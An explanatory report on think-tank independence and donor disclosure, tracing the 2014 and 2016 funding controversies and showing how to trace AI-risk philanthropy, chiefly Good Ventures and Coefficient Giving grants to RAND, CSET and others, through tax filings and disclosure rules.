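# Think-tank independence and donor disclosure in AI safety philanthropy

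## What think-tank independence means and where the disclosure norms came from

A think tank is a nonprofit organisation or university centre that produces policy research and advice for government and the public. The United States has close to 1,800 of them, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Debate Over Foreign Funding of U.S. Think Tanks* (2014). Most give their work away, so they rely on money from foundations, companies, rich individuals, and the US or foreign governments. Since at least 2017, some of that money has come from foundations whose backers fear that advanced AI could do harm on a very large scale, and critics have asked whether the resulting advice is independent of its funders.

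That question predates AI policy. Journalists and think-tank presidents argued over it in 2014, about money from foreign governments, and again in 2016, about money from corporations. Most of what people now expect of donor-funded think tanks comes from those two disputes.

### What a think tank does and who pays for it

Washington think tanks write mainly for officials and congressional staff. Ben Freeman, who studies think-tank money at the Quincy Institute, told the Human Rights Foundation that their scholars testify before committees, help offices prepare for hearings, circulate their reports and sometimes help draft bills. Strobe Talbott, then president of the Brookings Institution, explained why officials need this work in an essay for The New Republic, *Think Tanks Should Take Money From Foreign Governments*. During his eight years in government, his colleagues were too busy with the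 day's crises to step back and test a policy against outside criticism, so they needed other people to do it for them.

The same essay explains that think tanks must keep raising money because, unlike universities with tuition fees or orchestras with subscribers, they have at best an endowment that covers part of their costs. Brookings had an unusually good endowment, but the income from it fell from about a third of operating revenue to 11 percent in a decade, according to The Washington Post's *At fast-growing Brookings, donors may have an impact on research agenda* (2014). Total revenue meanwhile grew from $32 million in 2003 to about $100 million in 2013. By the Post's count, corporations rose from 7 to 25 percent of donors giving at least $50,000 a year over that period, and overseas donors rose from 6 to 22 percent. Brookings disputed the method because some gifts in an annual list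 cover several years of spending. Its own figures for 2011 to 2014 showed modest growth in corporate and foreign-government support.

A think tank's politics partly determine which donors it attracts. Inside Philanthropy's *The Fall of the Think Tank* attributes Brookings's corporate funding to its centrism, since many other funders had become openly partisan and companies were among the few that still wanted centrist work. The Urban Institute relied on government contracts instead.

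Foundations used to offer general support, which a recipient may spend on any part of its mission, but by the 2010s more of them preferred to earmark grants for a named project, topic or result. In 2016 Kimberly Churches, the managing director of Brookings, spoke wistfully to reporters of the post-war donors who gave a million dollars and let the recipient decide how to spend it.

An official should care who paid for research because she usually cannot check it herself and relies on the author having followed the evidence. If a donor settled the answer in advance, she learns only what the donor wants, which a lobbyist could have told her. Talbott and Churches used this point to defend their trade in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Safeguarding Charity Independence* (2016). Research that a donor bought to support its own views, they wrote, "would be worth little to them, since it would lose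 credibility". By this reasoning, a sensible donor has no reason to corrupt a think tank, which would in any case have good reason to refuse.

The argument holds only if readers know that a donor bought the conclusion. If the purchase is secret, the conclusion keeps its credibility. Concern for its reputation can restrain a think tank only if outsiders can see its funding and the terms attached. This is the strongest argument for donor disclosure, which means publishing who gave money, how much and for what purpose.

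### Three freedoms

People who argue about independence often mean different things by it. They may mean a scholar's freedom to choose questions, to reach whatever conclusions the evidence supports, or to publish those conclusions. A donor can take away one of these freedoms and leave the other two intact.

Donors get most of what they want by influencing which questions are studied. A Washington lobbyist described the general rule to The Washington Post: "You can buy attention, but not a point of view or an outcome." In November 2012 a lawyer working with Peter B. Lewis, an insurance billionaire who wanted marijuana legalised, visited Brookings, which had by then co-hosted one seminar on the subject. The Post found that from early 2013 Brookings scholars produced at least 20 seminars, papers and opinion pieces that considered legalisation. Lewis gave $500,000 before his death. Nobody seems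 to have told the scholars what to think. One of them, Jonathan Rauch, said that they had wanted to do the work anyway and were delighted to find a funder.

Rauch describes a selection effect, in which donor and scholar agree because the donor chose someone who already agreed. In his account the scholar hasn't sold his opinion, but the official is in a harder position because she sees 20 events on one side of a question and none on the questions nobody paid for.

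Donors sometimes ask directly what a study will conclude. When Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, was raising money for research on armed drones, a potential backer asked whether she was going to say that drones are bad, because it would not fund research that reached that conclusion. Brookings staff call work on such terms "Jeopardy" research, after the quiz show in which the answer comes first. Brookings has at least one doubtful case of its own. In 2010, promoters of a railway between Atlanta and Macon agreed to pay Brookings and outside researchers $200,000 for an economic study, which forecast large benefits. Brookings officials later said that the study had not gone through proper review and fell short of their standards.

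A donor rarely has to suppress a finished report to influence what a think tank publishes, because scholars who expect trouble may leave material out themselves. After a donor with apparent ties to the Turkish government suspended its support over a Brookings scholar's remarks, a colleague said anonymously in 2014 that self-censorship was what affected the institution over time.

A firewall, meaning the internal rules that stop donors from shaping research, can cover all three freedoms or only some of them, depending on its wording. The standard clause in Brookings gift agreements, which Talbott (2016) reprinted in *New York Times Allegations and Response*, is broad. It reserves to the scholars decisions on "the research agenda, content, product, outcomes, use and distribution of resulting publications". The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank on world poverty, promised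 less in September 2014. It said its donors had no role in determining its findings or its efforts to publicise them, but that statement did not cover who picks the questions. Even the Brookings clause gives limited protection on that point, because a scholar who is formally free to study anything will still tend to study what has funding.

### Norway, Qatar and the 2014 investigation

On 7 September 2014 the New York Times published a front-page investigation by Lipton, Williams and Confessore (2014), *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks*. The reporters counted at least 64 foreign governments, state-controlled bodies and officials that had contributed to 28 large American research organisations since 2011. Gifts and commitments came to at least $92 million over four years. The reporters could not give a full total because few of the think tanks published amounts and none published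 the terms of their agreements.

The reporters knew the terms of Norway's funding because the country's open-records law let them obtain the correspondence. In 2013 the Norwegian foreign ministry had signed a $5 million agreement with the Center for Global Development. The project documents set the goal of persuading Washington officials to double American spending on protecting forests abroad, to $500 million a year. A progress report listed the "target group" as "U.S. policy makers." The center credited Norway's money with helping it arrange a meeting at the Treasury, and its scholars got language from the research into a White House advisory commission's report. When the reporters showed these papers to Todd Moss, the center's chief operating officer, he said "Yikes" and promised to consult lawyers. The legal concern was that such work might fall under the Foreign Agents Registration Act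 (FARA), which requires those who do political work for foreign principals to register with the Justice Department. Three FARA specialists thought that the center and Brookings had both done things that called for registration, but Brookings's general counsel disagreed.

Qatar agreed to give Brookings $14.8 million over four years for a centre in Doha and a project on American relations with the Islamic world. (Brookings described it to Tablet as a three-year pledge.) Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow at the Doha centre, said that when he applied for the post, an interviewer told him not to take positions critical of the Qatari government. "There was a no-go zone," he said, though nobody had written it down. When the parties revised their agreement in 2012, Qatar's foreign ministry announced that the centre would reflect "the bright image of Qatar" in the world's media.

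Ali's testimony is hard to weigh. James McGann, a University of Pennsylvania scholar who ranked the world's think tanks every year, objected in JNS's *How independent is a think tank funded by Hamas-backing Qatar?* that Ali had spent only three months in Doha and could hardly have known the institution. But the short stay does little to weaken Ali's most specific claim, which is about what an interviewer told him not to write. Brookings pointed to Doha papers that questioned Qatar's education reforms and criticised its support for militants in Syria. Such published criticism is better evidence than any policy statement, and it shows at least that the zone did not cover all criticism of Qatar. According to its *FAQs about Brookings' Approach to Foreign Funding*, Brookings declined to renew the Qatari funding in 2017 and later closed the Doha centre.

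The Center for Global Development had a stronger case than the New York Times's front-page story suggested. Its *CGD Statement on New York Times Story on Think Tank Funding* (2014), published the same day, stressed that the center already listed Norway's grant on its website. A longer statement five days later added that the center's forest work predated the grant by years, citing a satellite tool for tracking forest loss it released in 2009 and its 2010 book on paying for results in foreign aid.

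*Think tanks peddle influence to foreign powers* (Davies, 2014) reports a defence from David Roodman, a former employee of the center. Roodman argued that independence is always a matter of degree, and that a think tank gains more of it by spreading its funding and by being careful and open about sources and terms. It should also be willing to criticise its funders. The center had consistently marked Norway very low on key components of its yearly index of how well rich countries' policies serve poor ones.

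This is good evidence that Norway's money did not buy favourable findings about Norway, but it does not answer the complaint about the forest grant. With that grant, the ministry was paying to change American policy, which the center could work towards while still giving Norway a low mark in an index. Robin Davies, an Australian aid-policy scholar who sat unpaid on one of the center's forest working groups, addressed the complaint more directly. He argued that Norway had paid the center to do more of what it already did, in pursuit of a benefit that the whole world would share, under a public agreement. He thought the target of doubling American spending was a little fanciful and said that a better agreement would have left it out.

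Davies also noted that reporters could tell the Norwegian story in such detail because both parties were unusually open. Think tanks that published less drew less criticism. Judging donors by the number of embarrassing documents in circulation therefore penalizes the honest ones, and comparisons of AI money with other money risk the same mistake.

Others rejected the investigation's premise. McGann, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, accused the reporters of confusing think tanks with lobbyists and said that an institution with many donors would not risk its reputation to please one of them. Talbott gave a "qualified yes" to accepting foreign money, saying that a think tank must never work for a government but may work with one. Rick Cohen responded to such assurances in Nonprofit Quarterly, writing that politicians also swear donations never sway them, and that charitable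 status does not prove an organisation is free of its funders' influence.

### Corporate donors in 2016

Two years later, two of the same reporters reported on companies in *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence* (Lipton and Williams, 2016). They drew on thousands of pages of internal memos and letters, many from the Brookings programme on cities. A confidential spreadsheet there tracked nearly 90 corporations, their priorities and the benefits Brookings might offer them.

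The home builder Lennar gave Brookings $400,000 from 2010 on, while pushing an $8 billion redevelopment in San Francisco against local protests. In 2011 Brookings named the project one of three "transformative investments" in the country. In 2014, while seeking another $50,000, Brookings offered to "provide public validation of San Francisco's efforts" through the press and made the Lennar executive in charge of the project an unpaid nonresident senior fellow.

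JPMorgan Chase gave Brookings $15.5 million, the largest corporate gift in the institution's history, and the two jointly ran a Global Cities Initiative. Under the contract, Brookings would control its conclusions and would not help the bank win business. Yet a Brookings scholar wrote that the project "must mean a marriage between JPMC corporate interests" and the institution's own thought leadership, and staff counted how many press reports mentioned the bank. Both documents can be sincere, because the contract protected the findings, while the bank mostly received events, introductions and public association with a respected institution.

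FedEx gave the Atlantic Council only $20,000 toward a study of transatlantic trade, according to WGBH (2016), the Boston public broadcaster that ran the story with the Times. Months before the study was complete, the think tank drafted a plan to launch it with members of Congress. The report recommended the lower tariffs that FedEx was lobbying for.

Talbott replied point by point. He conceded that the wording of the 2014 memorandum with Lennar was inappropriate, that Brookings scholars should have found an independent way to check their choice of the San Francisco project, and that Brookings should have disclosed Lennar's funding at events where the two appeared together. But he maintained that the project deserved its praise and had competed with applications from many other cities. He also identified what looks like a clear error. The Times had linked money from Lennar's solar division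 to the cities programme's research on rooftop solar power, but by his account the division's only gift was $50,000 to a different programme in January 2016. Like Roodman, he cited scholars who had disappointed a donor. Hitachi, which sells technology for "smart cities", had given $1.8 million over a decade, and two Brookings scholars had written that the technology-first approach to cities had failed.

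He rejected the general charge, writing that Brookings had already tightened its rules in 2015 and that the reporters had presented a few missteps as normal practice. The memos make this defense only half convincing, because even if the promise to Lennar was an exception, keeping a spreadsheet of 90 companies and their possible benefits was a routine practice.

### The norms that emerged

No authority wrote these norms down, and each institution decides how many of them to adopt. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) criticizes American think tanks for having no common code of ethics like the one journalists use. Still, defenders and critics of think tanks came to ask for largely the same four things.

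- **Publish donors and amounts.** In May 2014 the campaign group Transparify issued its first ratings in *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them?* (2014). The Center for Global Development had started to publish detailed donor accounts under pressure from such campaigners, and now lists every grant above $30,000. By August 2016 Brookings had stopped taking anonymous gifts from corporations.
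- **Keep donors out of the findings.** Talbott and Churches wanted this written into every proposal and gift agreement. If a donor tried to influence the results, they said, Brookings would refuse the gift or return it, and had done so several times. A 2017 dispute over Google's money at the think tank New America put the principle under more strain.
- **Diversify.** A think tank that can afford to lose any one donor can afford to annoy it. In 2014 Brookings said that no donor supplied more than 2.5 percent of its budget.
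- **Declare conflicts of interest.** A conflict of interest is a situation in which a second interest could sway a judgement, whether or not it does. Brookings set up a committee on such conflicts and in late 2015 extended its rules to nonresident fellows, the status that Lennar's executive had held.

Each of these answers an abuse from the two investigations, but none does much about the choice of questions. Talbott and Churches thought it proper to consult a donor on a project's concept, so long as the scholars decided the rest. As a remedy, McGann urged donors to give general support, and a speaker in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) likewise held that the form of a grant shapes a think tank's autonomy more than the donor's identity does. That may well be right, but a think tank cannot adopt this remedy as a rule of its own because it depends on the donor's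 restraint.

### AI-risk philanthropy

AI-risk philanthropy means grants intended to reduce the chance of large-scale harm from advanced AI. Much of it comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. They have given away more than $5 billion through their private foundation, Good Ventures, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff and relies on recommendations from Coefficient Giving, a separate grantmaker that the couple built with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It changed its name to mark an effort to serve other donors as well, who supplied over $200 million in 2025. The grantmaker began funding AI safety work in 2015, and Tuna says this work includes support for think tanks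 that develop policy responses.

It has never hidden that it wants to affect policy. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* opens with a model from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force whose report on loose Soviet nuclear weapons helped to produce an act of Congress within months. The same essay admits to deep uncertainty about which AI policies would do good or harm, and disclaims any concrete list of policy goals, which sets it apart from Norway's $500 million target. Its grants up to 2020 went to several Washington institutions, among them the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which had also featured in both Times investigations. Four recipients matter most for what follows:

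- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 and studies what AI and other new technologies mean for national security.
- RAND is a large research institute that has advised the US government, mostly under contract, since the 1940s.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a defence and foreign-policy think tank whose staff often move in and out of government.
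- The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a later arrival, places technology specialists as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

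## How to find out who pays for AI policy research

Judging whether CSET or RAND is independent of a donor first requires identifying the donor. American law requires private foundations to publish every grant they make but doesn't require think tanks to disclose the grants they receive. Most AI-risk money comes from foundations, so a searcher can usually trace it through their published grants. Money from a company or a foreign ministry is much harder to trace.

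### Form 990 and Form 990-PF

Most tax-exempt organisations file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Think tanks are mostly public charities, which file Form 990. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, file Form 990-PF. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9772, the "Foreign Funding Transparency Act"* (2026), written by the congressional staff who explain tax bills, lists the filing thresholds. A charity with at least $200,000 in yearly receipts or $500,000 in assets must file the full Form 990, and a smaller one may file a shorter version. A charity that normally takes in $50,000 or less sends only a brief electronic notice. Private foundations must file Form 990-PF whatever their size.

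A think tank's Form 990 shows its total income, its spending and what it pays its leaders. The public copy breaks revenue down by broad type but names no donors, even though donations usually make up most of the money. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9772, Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026), current law does not require an organisation to disclose whether any foreign national has given to it. The form is less useful for a university centre such as CSET, because Georgetown files one return for the whole university.

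Private foundations list the recipient, amount and stated purpose of each grant on Form 990-PF. Anyone may read these forms, and Good Ventures' *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 is marked "Open to Public Inspection" on its cover. Any grant Good Ventures pays directly to a think tank therefore becomes public eventually. A foreign ministry files nothing comparable in the United States, so reporters had to use Norwegian law to expose Norway's agreement with the Center for Global Development. A corporate foundation must list its gifts, but the company can leave out gifts from its own budget.

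The main weakness of Form 990-PF is delay. The newest return on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page covers the financial year ending in June 2024, so grants from July 2024 onwards do not appear there.

### What witnesses tell the House

When think-tank scholars testify, the House asks them to disclose some of their funding. Its Truth in Testimony rule at first covered only federal grants and contracts. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, recounts how Representative Jackie Speier proposed extending the rule to money from foreign governments after a 2014 New York Times investigation. The House did so in 2015.

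The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out the rule for the Congress that sits until January 2027. A witness from outside government must submit a curriculum vitae and disclose:

- federal grants and contracts, and any contracts, grants or payments from foreign governments, that the witness or an entity the witness represents received in the past 36 months and that relate to the subject of the hearing;
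- any post as a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of an organisation with an interest in that subject.

The House-wide disclosure rule does not require witnesses to name private American donors. A scholar whose whole programme is funded by a foundation can testify about AI regulation and fill in the form truthfully without mentioning the foundation. The same is true of a scholar whose programme is funded by an arms manufacturer. Only the question about fiduciary posts could reveal a link to AI-risk philanthropy, since a witness who sat on a foundation's board would have to name the foundation if it had an interest in the hearing.

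House committees may ask witnesses to disclose more than the House does. Foreign Affairs asks about foreign money that a witness is still negotiating, and Armed Services asks about military contractors. *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*, in the Quincy Institute's online magazine Responsible Statecraft, praises a Hudson Institute scholar who named Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics before a hearing on drone swarms. A committee that handles AI bills could add its own question about foundations.

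Witnesses can easily avoid even the question about foreign money. It covers the witness and any entity the witness represents, so a scholar who testifies in a "personal capacity" can leave out the employer's funding. A House Rules Committee spokesman told POGO that the wording of the invitation determines whether a witness represents an employer. Responsible Statecraft found that 90 of 137 think-tank witnesses since 2021 had used this exception. Compliance was also inconsistent. For 2016 to 2018, POGO found no public form for about 77 percent of non-government witnesses before the Armed Services Committee, though the committee said it had received some forms and not posted them. The Senate had no equivalent rule when either organisation wrote.

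### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) can compel a think tank to disclose a funder if the funder is foreign and the think tank acts as its agent. This "foreign principal" may be a government, company or charity. The law's definition of political activities includes almost anything meant to influence American officials or the public on policy. A think tank that registers must disclose the relationship, what it does for the funder and what it earns from it.

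Several exemptions narrow the law. People engaged only in scholastic, academic or scientific work need not register. Agents of foreign principals other than governments can often register instead under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the general law on lobbyists. The law firm Covington writes on its blog, Inside Political Law, that the Justice Department has also indicated that nonprofits may use an exemption written for commercial activity, but that many may hesitate to rely on it because the department's proposed rule of January 2025 was in limbo. *Whose Thinking?*, ElGarhy's law-journal note on think tanks, describes the whole regime as "unclearly targeted, largely ignored, and barely enforced."

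A grant from Good Ventures to RAND raises no issue under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), because both are American. But one AI policy organisation has faced a complaint under the act. On 21 November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland, arguing that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a UK-based nonprofit, should have registered (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That week the Centre was co-hosting an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute, a British government body. Cruz asked for all of the Justice Department's correspondence with the Centre about registration since January 2023.

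Cruz has a good case on political activity. The Centre had sent comments to federal agencies and spoken at a Senate forum on AI, and by his account its staff had personally lobbied policymakers in Washington. The definition of political activity is broad enough to cover all three.

It is much less clear whose agent the Centre was. Cruz calls it a "principal of a foreign agent", which confuses the relationship that FARA regulates and can be read in two ways. If he means that the British government was the principal, the evidence is weak. He cites the conference and some research collaborations with the institute, but governments hold conferences with many bodies they do not direct, and he offers nothing to show that the institute ordered, requested or controlled the Centre's work in Washington.

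Alternatively, the British organisation is the principal and its American branch, which Cruz calls a shell with a virtual office, is the agent. The law firm Wiley reads him roughly this way in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024). This reading fits the statute better, since a parent organisation does direct its subsidiary. But registration on that basis would mainly reveal that the American branch works for the British Centre, which Cruz had already learned from public company registers.

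Cruz's abridged quotation from the statute also makes foreign financing alone seem enough to meet the legal test. Under the full text of section 611(c), a person can count as a foreign principal's agent by acting at the request or under the direction of an intermediary that the principal largely finances. Foreign money without any request or direction does not make someone an agent. In any case, Cruz names no funder of the Centre, foreign or American.

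Cruz discusses only the academic exemption, and he is probably right that an organisation that also lobbies cannot use it. He leaves out the lobbying-law and commercial exemptions, which could matter if the principal is a British charity rather than the British state. On the evidence in the letter, he had reason to ask about the American branch, but his accusation about the British government was weak. He set a deadline of 12 December 2024. Wiley's alert, published six days earlier, reported no reply from the department.

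### Bills on foreign money

Members of the current Congress have introduced several bills to widen disclosure, but none of the three main ones would require a think tank to name the American foundations that fund it.

The narrowest proposal is the *Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act* (H.R. 3966), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 12 June 2025. It would make public certain gifts to charities from foreign governments and political parties, which would address the complaint about Norway and Qatar fairly directly.

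The U.S. Senate's *Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency Act* (FRONT Act) went to the Foreign Relations Committee on 16 July 2025. It would extend the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) to nonprofits that take money, or anything else of value, from people or entities of China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries. Covington's lawyers warn in Inside Political Law that, as drafted, even a trivial gift seems to trigger registration, however the nonprofit uses it. A foundation would fall under the act only if it took such money itself.

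The Foreign Funding Transparency Act, H.R. 9772, has gone furthest. On 22 July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee replaced the bill's text with a substitute and approved it by 23 votes to 18, according to its *Full Committee Markup* (2026). The committee reported the bill to the full House on 27 August, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026). The version that Representative David Schweikert introduced would require each larger tax-exempt organisation to report its total contributions from foreign nationals and the amount that came from each "country of concern". Donors' names would stay private. As a tax-exempt private foundation, Good Ventures would have to report any foreign gifts it received, but its grants to American think tanks would not count towards their foreign totals.

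A fourth bill, which the committee approved the same day, may matter more for funding for work on AI risk. The Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act (H.R. 9721) concerns established charities that receive and manage donations for projects without their own tax exemption. The charity and the project can both be American. The accounting firm EY (2026) reports that the bill would require fuller disclosure of these arrangements and tax some improper uses of a charity as a conduit.

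All four bills lapse if they have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What think tanks publish by choice

Any donor disclosure beyond these rules is voluntary. The Quincy Institute graded 50 leading American think tanks on a five-star scale in *Big Ideas and Big Money*, the 2025 brief that launched its funding tracker. A think tank earns one star for publishing a donor list, one for listing no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more, and one for updating the list every year. Publishing exact donation amounts earns two more stars. Publishing ranges instead earns one, if there are at least four ranges.

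By this measure, nine think tanks were fully transparent, 23 were partly transparent and 18 disclosed nothing, though elsewhere the brief lists ten with four or five stars. CNAS and the Center for Strategic and International Studies each had four stars. The American Enterprise Institute, a prominent conservative think tank, had none, though the moderator of one of its events had thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman from the stage for their support.

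In 2026 Quincy extended the tracker to 75 foreign policy think tanks. About 40 percent of them disclose no donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*. This does not show that secrecy grew from 36 percent, because the earlier list came from a general ranking of think tanks, with foreign policy institutions replacing the non-American entries.

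A survey by On Think Tanks found a lower rate of disclosure than the Quincy study did. Only 35 percent of the North American think tanks that responded disclose their funding sources, compared with 67 percent in Asia and 58 percent in Africa. The critic who reported these figures in an article also co-wrote the Quincy study, but the two findings rest on separate data. They probably differ because they cover different think tanks, since well-known Washington institutions face more pressure than most to disclose their funding.

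A think tank with a high transparency score is open about its donors but may still depend on them. Quincy's examples of transparent institutions include the Berggruen Institute, which has a single donor.

The tracker is also of little use for tracing AI-risk money, because it counts gifts from foreign governments, the US government and large Pentagon contractors but not from foundations. Its entry for CNAS shows $6.6 million from contractors over five years and no total for philanthropy. Quincy attributes this choice partly to limited resources and partly to its mission of opposing a militarised foreign policy. Those are fair reasons to collect some figures before others, but readers cannot use the best-known public database on think-tank funding to compare contractor and foundation funding. Quincy also recommends a law that would make policy nonprofits disclose corporate and government donors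 above $10,000, but the proposal does not mention foundations.

Voluntary donor lists also leave out the names of anonymous donors. The 50 think tanks reported at least $14 million in anonymous gifts in 2023. Brookings doesn't let companies or governments give anonymously, but it allows foundations and individuals to do so case by case. It took just under $4 million from nine unnamed sources that year. If one of the nine was a private foundation, its grant is still listed on its own Form 990-PF, which is public.

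### One search from start to finish: RAND

A reader can look for gifts to RAND for work on AI risk in the donor's grants database, the foundation's tax return and RAND's list of funders.

The database is the most informative source. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, filed under potential risks from advanced AI. The entry names Luke Muehlhauser as the staff member who recommended the gift and lists what RAND's president, Jason Matheny, used it for, including a technology policy training programme and a new research centre on China. Links at the foot of the page lead to three more gifts. Good Ventures publishes the same kind of record on its own site. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* adds a gift from April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives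 (2025)* adds one from May 2025. The six gifts total $32 million.

But the entry for October 2023 describes the money as a gift from Open Philanthropy and does not name the legal entity that paid it. The database is also voluntary, so a gift may have been made even if it isn't listed. The tax return helps with both problems. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a page compiled from IRS filings, lists nine payments from Good Ventures to RAND under 2023 and 2024, totaling $39.3 million. The $10.5 million is among them, so Good Ventures paid it.

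The return gives much less detail about purpose, describing all nine payments as "general support". Some match the AI-risk gifts in the database, but one of $10 million, one of $2 million and two of $666,667 have no obvious counterpart there. Those four may have been for AI or for something else, since Good Ventures also funds work on subjects such as global health and pandemics. These records therefore don't show that the whole $39.3 million was for AI.

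Sites that compile tax returns also introduce errors. Grantable lists the $10.5 million under 2023, while GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists it under 2024, probably because the foundation's financial year straddles the two. GrantExec also wrongly places Georgetown University in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It is safer to match payments by amount than by year, and to check the original return before relying on a listing.

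RAND's own list, *How We're Funded*, is the hardest to use. It names funders who gave or paid at least $100,000 in the 2025 financial year but doesn't give amounts. Scored on Quincy's questions, it would earn at most three stars. The list omits Good Ventures, even though the database records a gift from Good Ventures to RAND in May 2025. The closest entry, under unrestricted gifts, is "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)".

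The National Philanthropic Trust sponsors donor-advised funds. A donor gives money to such a sponsor, which becomes the money's legal owner, and then advises the sponsor on where to send it. The 2025 money probably reached RAND this way, which would explain the missing name. A payment from the trust would appear on the trust's Form 990, and a search of Good Ventures' return for "RAND" would miss it. The entry also does not show whose money it was, because Coefficient Giving now advises donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. RAND did name the adviser, although it did not have to. A RAND fundraising page likewise thanks Open Philanthropy, and not Good Ventures, for giving $5 million or more.

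The list includes donors who don't appear in Coefficient Giving's database. One is Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI-risk work. His gift is one of the few from AI-risk donors that H.R. 9772, as introduced, might cover, because the bill classifies individual donors by citizenship. If so, RAND would add the amount to its foreign total but would not have to name him.

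### Blind spots

Funding is easiest to trace when one foundation pays one think tank directly, and harder to trace when it comes through a pooled fund. In October 2024, for example, the Audacious Project, which gathers money from many donors for large charitable projects, announced about $38 million for Canary, a plan to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. RAND shares the project with METR, a nonprofit that develops such tests. METR reported in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that its share was about $17 million, which leaves roughly $21 million, presumably for RAND.

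The Audacious Project does not appear on RAND's list for 2025. One contributor can be identified from the funder's own reporting, because the High Tide Foundation reported paying RAND $333,334 for Canary. RAND lists High Tide among its grantmakers but does not connect it to AI, so someone who did not already know about Canary would have no reason to look for the payment.

Charities that pass on other people's money pose a similar problem. Grantable lists $1 million to RAND in 2024 from Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs give to charity. It gives the purpose as "fund charitable activities" and doesn't name the entrepreneurs. RAND's list also includes Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and other sponsors of donor-advised funds, but doesn't name the funds' advisers. Readers can't tell from these entries whether any of them include AI-risk money.

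Funding for political arms is even harder to trace. A policy group can set up a sister organisation to lobby or support candidates, and that organisation files its own Form 990 without donors' names. The House Ways and Means Committee complains that nobody can tell whether a foreigner gave to a tax-exempt organisation that later donated to a political committee, and the same is true of gifts from rich Americans. A private foundation would still report a grant to such a group on its Form 990-PF, but an individual who gives directly files no public return showing the gift.

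Finally, a donor can pay for a person instead of a project. When a third party funds a fellow at a think tank or in a congressional office, the host gains a staff member and may have no gift to report. Horizon, which places fellows in both, received $11.84 million from Good Ventures in the return that GrantExec summarises. The stated purpose is again "general support", which doesn't show where the fellows went.

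## How to weigh one funder's share and the terms of its grants

A list of payments shows who funded a think tank, but not whether the think tank could risk displeasing a donor. That depends on the donor's share of its income and on how much the donor specified in advance about the use of the money. A donor who supplies 2 percent of the budget and pays for one named report may have less influence over a think tank than a donor who supplies 90 percent and sets no written conditions.

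### The dependence ratio

The dependence ratio measures one donor's share of an organisation's income over a period:

*dependence ratio = the donor's grants, spread over the years they cover ÷ the organisation's total revenue in those years*

Think tanks often receive several years of money in one award, so a funder's share of a given year's income depends on how the award is spread across those years. The Gates Foundation's *RAND Corporation* (2025) records a commitment of $2,317,020 to RAND for a study of how automatic enrolment affects school students. The grant runs for 59 months, which comes to about $471,000 a year. A reader who counted the whole grant in 2025 would overstate the foundation's share that year about fivefold, and would find no Gates money for the study in 2026, when RAND was still spending it.

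It is worth computing the ratio twice, for the whole institution and for the unit that does the work in question. Qatar's pledge of $14.8 million over four years came to $3.7 million a year, under 4 percent of Brookings's revenue of about $100 million. The Doha centre that the pledge helped to pay for almost certainly depended on it far more heavily. If Qatar had walked away, a Brookings scholar of American cities would hardly have noticed, while a scholar in Doha might have lost his job. (Even 4 percent is more than the 2.5 percent that Brookings gave in 2014 as the most any donor supplied. Perhaps Qatar paid unevenly, or Brookings calculated the share differently.)

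One funder's share of an organisation's income is only a rough measure of single-funder dependence, which means that losing one donor would end or sharply cut the organisation's work. An organisation with large reserves can keep going for some years after losing a major funder, while one with no reserves may not survive losing a fifth of its income. There is no set share at which dependence begins.

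### CSET

Open Philanthropy funded the launch of CSET with a five-year, $55 million grant awarded in January 2019, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* records another $8 million in January 2021, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records $38.92 million over three years. The three grants total $101.9 million.

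Press reports usually give the 2021 money as $42 million, a figure that comes from CSET. The centre announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by that amount and that total funding for 2019 to 2025 now exceeded $100 million. *CSET receives $42 million grant*, in Georgetown's student newspaper The Hoya, called this the centre's third round of funding, so it must correspond to the August grant. CSET's figure is therefore about $3 million higher than Open Philanthropy's, and neither organisation explains the difference. Adding only the $55 million and the $42 million also leaves out the $8 million from January.

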